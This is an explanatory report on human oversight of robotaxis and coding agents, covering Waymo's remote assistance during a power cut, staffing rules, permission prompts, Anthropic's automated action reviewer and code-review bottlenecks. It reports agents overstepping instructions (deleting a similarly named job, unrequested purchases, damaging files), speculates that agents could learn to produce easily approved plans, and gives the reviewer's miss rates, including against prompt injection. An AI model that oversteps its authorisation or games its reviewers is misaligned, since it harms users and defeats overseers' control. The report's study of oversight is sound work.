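All seven companies say their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when an assistant suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist on it, but much less so when the assistant answers a factual question that the software could not resolve itself. Markey's report raises the possibility that latency or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to the incident. Both seem unlikely, since the assistant worked in Michigan and the car and the bus were stationary.

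A single case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Waymo has not published one. As a precaution, Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would add a few seconds at a place where the car should probably be waiting anyway.

The Austin school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses since the start of the school year, and a month before this incident Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB also looked into another case in Austin on 25 March. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB's final report will probably take 12 to 24 months.

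### When hundreds of cars meet the same problem

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the cars then wait for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

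For the first few hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Ordinary traffic jams, rather than a shortage of assistants, caused some of the stops.

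Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The timing does seem to have mattered more than the total. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. If every crossing had needed 30 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants could have done the work, about 58 hours in total, in 50 minutes, so they could easily have handled the same requests spread over an afternoon.

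Staffing for average demand fails here because it relies on cars needing help at different times. If each of 3,000 cars independently needs help 1% of the time, an average of 30 need it at once and the number rarely exceeds 45, so 70 assistants would be more than enough. But if a power cut leaves one in ten of the 829 cars in the area needing help at once, those 83 cars plus about 22 from the rest of the fleet bring the total to 105. If the share is one in four, the total is about 229. Pooling assistants across cities helps with chance peaks in demand, but not with a surge this large from a single cause.

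Stopped robotaxis can cause others to stop. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. A system that treats each request separately has no good way to choose which to answer first.

San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo by phone during the power cut. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, reports that dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars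 that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records were not designed to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

Those 31 calls would have kept one line busy for only about half of the five hours. Unless many other people were calling, one or two staff who did nothing else could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed answers on the emergency hotline, which was meant to back up the assistance service.

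Most of the 42 incidents came after Waymo began sending cars back to their depots at about 3 p.m. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after it had suspended rides. Many cars were still on the street then and had to return to their depots through the dark intersections. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

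Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Reducing requests this way costs less than keeping a hundred extra assistants on duty for a rare event, but it removes part of the human check. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants had corrected them at dark signals, which Waymo has not said.

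The fix may also be too specific, since an earthquake would raise different questions. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. As a more general safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary. In a power cut, this would help only if Zoox did it before the cars got stuck.

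### Is stopping safe enough?

The companies' main answer to Markey is that their cars don't depend on remote help for safety. If the connection fails, the car reaches what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping. Markey replies in his report that a car that stops working without a connection does depend on people, and that it may not be able to get off the road without their guidance.

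The companies have the stronger argument about collisions. A car may need people's help to finish a trip but not to avoid a crash. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. In the San Francisco failure, the cars mainly blocked streets.

Markey's second point is harder to answer. A stopped car may protect its passengers while it holds up an ambulance. Waymo says in its letter that its cars look for a place to pull over when they can't maintain a stable connection. But in San Francisco, cars waited at intersections because answers were slow to arrive, and a fallback that responds only to a lost connection would not help. Making the car move out of the way when a request goes unanswered for a set time would cover both cases, if the car could find somewhere to go. Stopping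 the entire fleet at once, as a kill switch stops a trading firm's orders, could make the blockage worse.

### Staffing ratios and other rules

Trial guidelines that China's Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. For Waymo's fleet of 3,000, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The 829 cars in the San Francisco power cut would have had 276 operators, enough unless more than a third of the cars needed help at once. On the earlier assumptions about wages and speed, the cost would rise from 88 cents to about $6.70 a ride. A fixed ratio therefore provides a lot of spare capacity, but the company has to keep paying for it even as its cars need less help.

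Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026 require remote assistants to be trained and to hold a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. Since 1 July, staff who know the car's situation must answer emergency responders' calls within 30 seconds. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size or hours after a failure. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists no minimum ratio of assistants to cars and no time limit for answering the cars' own requests.

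California's new reporting duty would also exclude most of the stops during December's power cut. Companies must report an "immobilization" only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and moves on when an assistant replies does not count. Fewer than 4% of the 1,593 stops in the power cut ended in a manual retrieval. The utilities regulator counts stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. San Francisco has asked the regulator to reject such claims.

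Texas tightened its rules in June 2026, after robotaxis blocked first responders there. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Proposals in Congress have concentrated on reporting and emergencies. In January 2026, Senator Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In March he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and promised a separate bill on latency and on assistants' location and qualifications, according to a later statement from his office (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill for national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced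 by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

An ordinance proposed in Minneapolis in September 2026 would set the strictest ratio, one person per car, by requiring every driverless car to carry a driver paid at least the minimum wage (Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). The driver could move a stuck car during a power cut, but paying one for each car would eliminate most of the savings from automation.

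## Coding agents: approving each action

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on its user's computer, so it can install programs, delete files or publish code. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to stop before most actions that could change something and ask its user to allow or deny them. These permission prompts don't create the time pressure of trading or of a robotaxi stopped in the road, because the agent waits for an answer. The limits on this kind of oversight are the number of prompts and how much attention users give to each.

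In August 2026 Anthropic began to make auto mode the default in place of the prompts. In this mode, a second AI model decides which actions may run. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change with data on how people answer permission prompts, drawn from real use and an experiment.

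### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most commands are routine, while a safe plan may still not be what the user wants. Still, the rejected plans show that the same users will say no when they have something they can judge.

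Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. Claude Code lets them write allow rules, which approve a kind of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% let it run anything through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

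*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Because all the reports are of accidents, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

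Users rely less on approval prompts as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which would move these users from in the loop to on the loop.

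That is plausible, but an interruption serves a different purpose from an approval prompt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions correct how the work is going. To prevent a harmful command, the user would have to notice it just before it ran, and a deletion can finish in under a second. Some turns are also too long for anyone to watch closely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

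People also seem to oversee agents less as the work gets harder. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, which partly compensates. But as with Waymo's requests for remote help, this doesn't work when the agent is confidently mistaken, because it doesn't ask.

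### One dangerous command per session

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran. This is the planted-error test that organisations can use on their own reviewers, with a sample large enough that chance had little effect on the result.

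The testers refused 143 of the commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

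Using the testers as a second check would have added almost nothing to the automated reviewer. They refused only 5% of the 116 commands it let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but part of the fall may be because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Preventing fatigue entirely would still leave a weak check, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

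There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and it benefits when customers leave the agent working for longer. Team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have hurt them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise such agents, points out that artificial tasks are a common weakness of controlled studies in this field. Anthropic also decided which commands counted as dangerous and wrote the rules that its reviewer enforces, so the 89% partly measures how well its classifications match its rules. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

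Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch fewer than half as many as the automated reviewer.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe, which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

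These are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic did not give the two flagging rates. Users also had to choose auto mode at the time, and those who did may have been doing different work. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is much better evidence.

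### People did better in another study

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher detection rate. In this preregistered experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and planning a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

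Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of their prompts deserved a refusal, compared with one prompt in a whole session for Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts. Each prompt also described in plain language what would happen, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a developer usually sees a command. So 13.6% is roughly what to expect when prompts are technical and almost always harmless, as they are for most coding agents, rather than a rate that applies to all human review.

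Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Of the participants who were asked to approve or reject each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

A second group had help from a model that allowed eight actions by itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven cases, slightly less than the first group. They answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and took 120 seconds instead of 142. But an automated reviewer that passes every suspicious action to a person can be no better than that person at stopping it. Auto mode mostly avoids this limit by refusing actions without asking a person.

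### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as it stood in March 2026. An action passes through up to three tiers.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the check.
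2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, since the user can review and undo them with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of the code).
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The automated reviewer works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

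The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It removes the results because they may contain instructions hidden in a web page or file. The reviewer therefore sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. When a user at Anthropic said "cancel my job", an agent searched for jobs with similar names and tried to delete the closest match. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

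When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If there is no user to ask, the action doesn't run. Besanson built the same denial by default into purchase orders. Denial usually does little harm to a coding session, because the agent can do other work.

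The reviewer also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at every check, but Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, so the message that set the limit can disappear. Only a written deny rule guarantees the limit. An instruction to confirm before acting, like Summer Yue's, can also be lost when the conversation is condensed.

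Each check delays the action and uses extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the effect on tokens, cost and latency may be small. Routine edits skip the reviewer and only flagged actions need the slower second stage, which helps keep the effect small. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged its individual and team subscribers for the reviewer's tokens.

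The error rates depend heavily on the test. In March Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It called the 17% "the honest number", though with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In the August study, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Outside testers hired by Anthropic tried it on artificial attacks, where its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. These figures don't prove that the reviewer improved between March and August, because each comes from a different set of cases.

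In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent may overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so they should catch such cases easily if they read the approval prompt. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action. The August study suggests that few people do this, but those who do should keep the prompts.

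### What a prompt is worth

To apply the break-even formula, suppose that one prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command, that a developer's time costs $90 an hour, and that answering a prompt takes eight seconds, about the average among Yan's participants who approved every action. Each answer then costs 20 cents. Dividing this by the chance that the developer catches a dangerous command on a given prompt gives the average loss such a command must cause for the check to pay for itself.

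| Check | Detection rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person, session average | 13.6% | $1,470 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $4,000 |
| Automated reviewer, if it also cost 20 cents | 89% | $225 |
| Person added to the automated reviewer | 0.6 points more | $35,000 |

An automated check probably costs much less than 20 cents. At one cent, the threshold would be $11. The automated reviewer would also block about four harmless actions for each dangerous one in the stream, but each of those blocks usually leads only to a retry. Human review also leaves the agent idle until someone returns to the screen, a delay the table doesn't include.

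By this formula, even poor review can be worthwhile when the alternative is no review. A one-second approval costs only 2.5 cents, and at 13.6% detection it would pay for itself if the average loss exceeded $184. The case for auto mode is that a better check exists and a hurried human check adds very little to it. In the table's last row, asking a person is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost tens of thousands of dollars, as it might with a company's production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review such high-stakes changes themselves.

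### When more review is less safe

Escalating more actions to a person can let more danger through, even if the person starts out perfect. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this with a simple model of a tiring reviewer. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

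Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A guard, made of fixed rules and an AI model, scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer. The safest threshold is in the middle, because a high one lets dangerous actions run without review and a low one tires the reviewer, who then starts to miss them.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
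|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The extra danger comes from harmless actions that use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. Suppose one of 100 actions is dangerous, its position is random, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25 actions. A reviewer who checks all 100 has a 56% chance of catching the dangerous one. If a guard escalates only 20, the reviewer never tires and catches the dangerous action whenever it is among them. Selective review is therefore safer if the guard escalates the dangerous action more than 56% of the time.

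Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people. That assumption almost guarantees that the best escalation rate is below 100%. The high percentages in the table also reflect an unusual set of actions, two thirds of which needed approval or should never have run.

The decline among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, is a rough check on Turan's conclusion. The relative drop is steep enough to support it, but the absolute drop is small because real reviewers started so far below 100%. A guard that kept every tester as alert as they were at the start would add at most 12 percentage points.

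Turan also found that judgements of risk differ a good deal. Three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, labelled the same 125 actions. The cautious persona labelled 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Any detection rate for coding agents, including Anthropic's 89%, therefore depends on someone's view of what is dangerous.

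### Fewer prompts or better ones

Anthropic and Amazon both argue for asking people less often. In its February study, Anthropic advised against rules that require a person to approve every action, saying they "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic's later data on prompts supports its advice against requiring approval for every action. Its proposed alternative is harder to apply, because someone who has switched the prompts off can also claim to be in a position to monitor and intervene.

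Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing ...* describes the company's alternative, which resembles the limits that trading firms set in advance. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. Every agent also has its own identity in the logs, and whoever deployed it remains responsible for what it does. That responsibility gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't undo damage such as a deleted database.

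In December 2026 Amazon's cloud division launched a product based on this approach, AWS Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to prove mathematically that an action satisfies a rule. In *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports that the division's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. (The figure is nearer 37% if errors are independent.) This overstates the danger, because agents notice and repair many of their own errors, but it shows why checking only a few steps is not enough. A person who spent eight seconds on each step would need more than two hours to check all 1,000. Rules can cover every step, but they stop a harmful action only if somebody foresaw it and wrote a rule against it.

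Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi also think that people oversee agents badly at present, but they blame the design of the systems. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong. Training could make this worse if developers treat a tired user's approvals as evidence of success, because the agent may then learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and approve.

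They suggest that developers of agents could add friction at important moments, for instance by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Developers could also let the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Organisations that use agents could plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break or a different task. They could also give the job of approving only to people who don't benefit from the output. That last rule would disqualify almost every Claude Code user, since the person who answers the prompts is usually the person who wants the work finished.

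The data best support presenting work in larger units. Someone who answers 200 prompts a day at eight seconds each spends about 27 minutes on them. That time would allow nine minutes for each of three plans, and users already examine plans critically. However, an agent may not follow its plan, so its actions still have to be checked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

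Approving actions one at a time also fails to catch cases where each action looks acceptable but together they do something forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, one of which links a request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences. The extra information helps only if people take the time to read it.

Giving people more control can also backfire. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach, the worst result of the three groups. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision, and when the prompts came they approved two thirds of the overreach. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but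 the study didn't test that explanation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down, and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They expect that people will not simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent asks permission to act. Most of their evidence about lost skills comes from other uses of automation, so the size of the effect for coding agents is uncertain. Anthropic's experiment does not show how large it is either, because it measured each tester in a single session. If the effect is large, it will matter most for the high-stakes changes that Anthropic still wants people to review, because auto mode gives reviewers less practice on all other changes.

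## Coding agents: reviewing finished work

People can check a coding agent's finished work even when software approves its individual actions. In most companies, a developer submits new code as a pull request. A colleague reads it, asks for changes if necessary, and approves it before anyone merges it into the shared code. The code doesn't reach customers before it is merged, so a reviewer has as much time as the company is willing to wait. But companies don't have enough reviewers, because agents write code much faster than people can read it.

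### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic has measured this shortage among its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 employees' agents worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study drew on personnel records, logs of AI use, output figures for several jobs, surveys, Slack activity, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

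The ratio depends on how the researchers counted hours. They calculated human hours by multiplying headcount by a 40-hour week. For agent hours, they counted only sessions that an employee had started, which left out agents that run without an employee directing them. They excluded waits of more than 30 minutes and added the hours of subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task. An engineer whose agent runs five subagents for an hour therefore adds at least five agent hours. The ratio was 19 to one in the research departments.

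Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, so on average about four of every five open sessions were waiting at any moment. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its headline from one employee's description of the job.

A waiting agent costs almost nothing, so this is less of a problem than it sounds. If the 80% includes sessions that people leave open overnight, much of the waiting happens after they go home. Hochstein (2026) also points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The bigger worry is that someone with a dozen agents waiting will read each result less carefully, which the waiting time doesn't measure.

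Agents also do little to help people choose what to look at first. Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, highlights an engineer's complaint that agents are like children who sound equally urgent whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding. The engineer has to open each session to find out which request matters, which leaves less attention for the important one.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Meta-work includes writing instructions for agents, reviewing plans and building dashboards, so only part of it is oversight. The measure is also rough, because an automated classifier labelled a sample of 2,000 sessions, each from a one-line summary. But some employees are clearly trying to automate the checking.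 Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and one that reviews another agent's output.

### What it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in interactive sessions. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the hours for four groups, and the other columns are calculated from those hours.

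| Group | Hours to read one person's weekly output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

In engineering and research, the weekly agent output per engineer is about 8.5 million tokens, or 6.36 million words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168. Each engineer would need more than ten colleagues reading full time, who would cost about $38,000 a week at $90 an hour.

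The estimate overstates how much reviewers need to read, because much of an agent's output consists of commands, progress notes and attempts that it later abandoned, and only a fraction ends up in a pull request. It also assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose. People looking for errors in code read more slowly, so reading all of the output carefully would take longer than estimated.

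An engineer who spends four hours a week reviewing can read about 1% of what the agents wrote. Even if errors were ten times as common in that 1% as in the output overall, the engineer would see only a tenth of all the errors. Choosing what to read probably matters more than reading it a little more carefully.

Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents and gives its engineers early access to new models. It also tripled in size within a year, and that growth alone could change how people work. It hasn't released the raw data. Other companies may be moving in the same direction, though. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

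### Is agent-written code worse?

If people read only a small part of what agents write, more bad code would probably get through. The Anthropic study looked for this by comparing agent-written code with code written by hand, where the same employee had committed both (saved them to the project's history) in the same month and directory. This removes many differences in skill and in the kind of project.

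The researchers then checked how much of each kind of code people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they explicitly reverted (undid) a change. They also counted signs of hasty work, such as comments that silence automatic warnings. Park reports no difference between agent-written and human-written code in how often people deleted or reverted it.

This is reassuring about the code's average quality, but less so about oversight, because people delete bad code only after they notice it is bad. If they read agent-written code less closely, they will find fewer of its faults, and some security flaws stay hidden for much longer than 90 days.

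Engineers also choose which work to give agents. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. In interviews, engineers said they preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to verify or where quality wasn't critical. If engineers still delegate this way, agents get the easier work, and they could perform somewhat worse than engineers on comparable tasks even if their work is reverted at the same rate.

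Higher output also means more faults to find, even if agents are as reliable as people. In the October 2026 study, commits per engineer had risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. If people revert 2% of commits, an engineer who used to make ten a week would have had one reverted every five weeks. With 5.1 times as many commits and the same revert rate, that engineer would now have about one reverted every week.

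### More pull requests, longer reviews

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied how AI coding tools changed work at 718 firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted the tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all the firms would have developed in similar ways without the tools.

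Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer works, had much smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the tasks and projects that teams completed in Jira, a program for tracking work, after firms adopted agents. They could rule out an increase of more than 12%. A gain of 5% or 10% remains possible and would be worth having, but it would be well below the growth in code. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger either, judging by a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each.

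Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of code updates. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed about the same size. It concludes that the problem is the quality of the drafts, so hiring more reviewers may be the wrong remedy.

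Quality also affects volume, because each returned draft needs another review. Suppose reviewers used to return each pull request 0.25 times on average and now return it 0.5 times. Each pull request then needs 1.5 reviews instead of 1.25. With 23% more pull requests, total reviews rise by 48%. A single reviewer who was busy 60% of the time would now be busy 89% of the time, and by the queue formula the mean wait would be about five times as long.

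In practice, reviewers are developers who also have code to write, so they can shorten the review queue by writing less of it. That may be one reason firms produced more code without finishing much more work.

Chen and Stratton interviewed a junior engineer on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person looked at the junior's work about once a week. An agent might fix a rejected draft in ten minutes, but the fix would then wait another week for review. Delivery time would therefore depend almost entirely on how many times the reviewer returned the work, and a faster agent would make almost no difference.

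Some of the increase in review may have other causes. Pipeline Mag mentions stricter approval rules after outages, which would lengthen reviews regardless of the drafts' quality. The data also end in March 2026 and average in earlier months, when agents were weaker, so today's drafts may need fewer revisions. Anthropic's engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day when the company adopted Claude Code in 2025. This suggests that review doesn't have to slow code down as much as it did at the average firm, though merged code isn't necessarily finished work.

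### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

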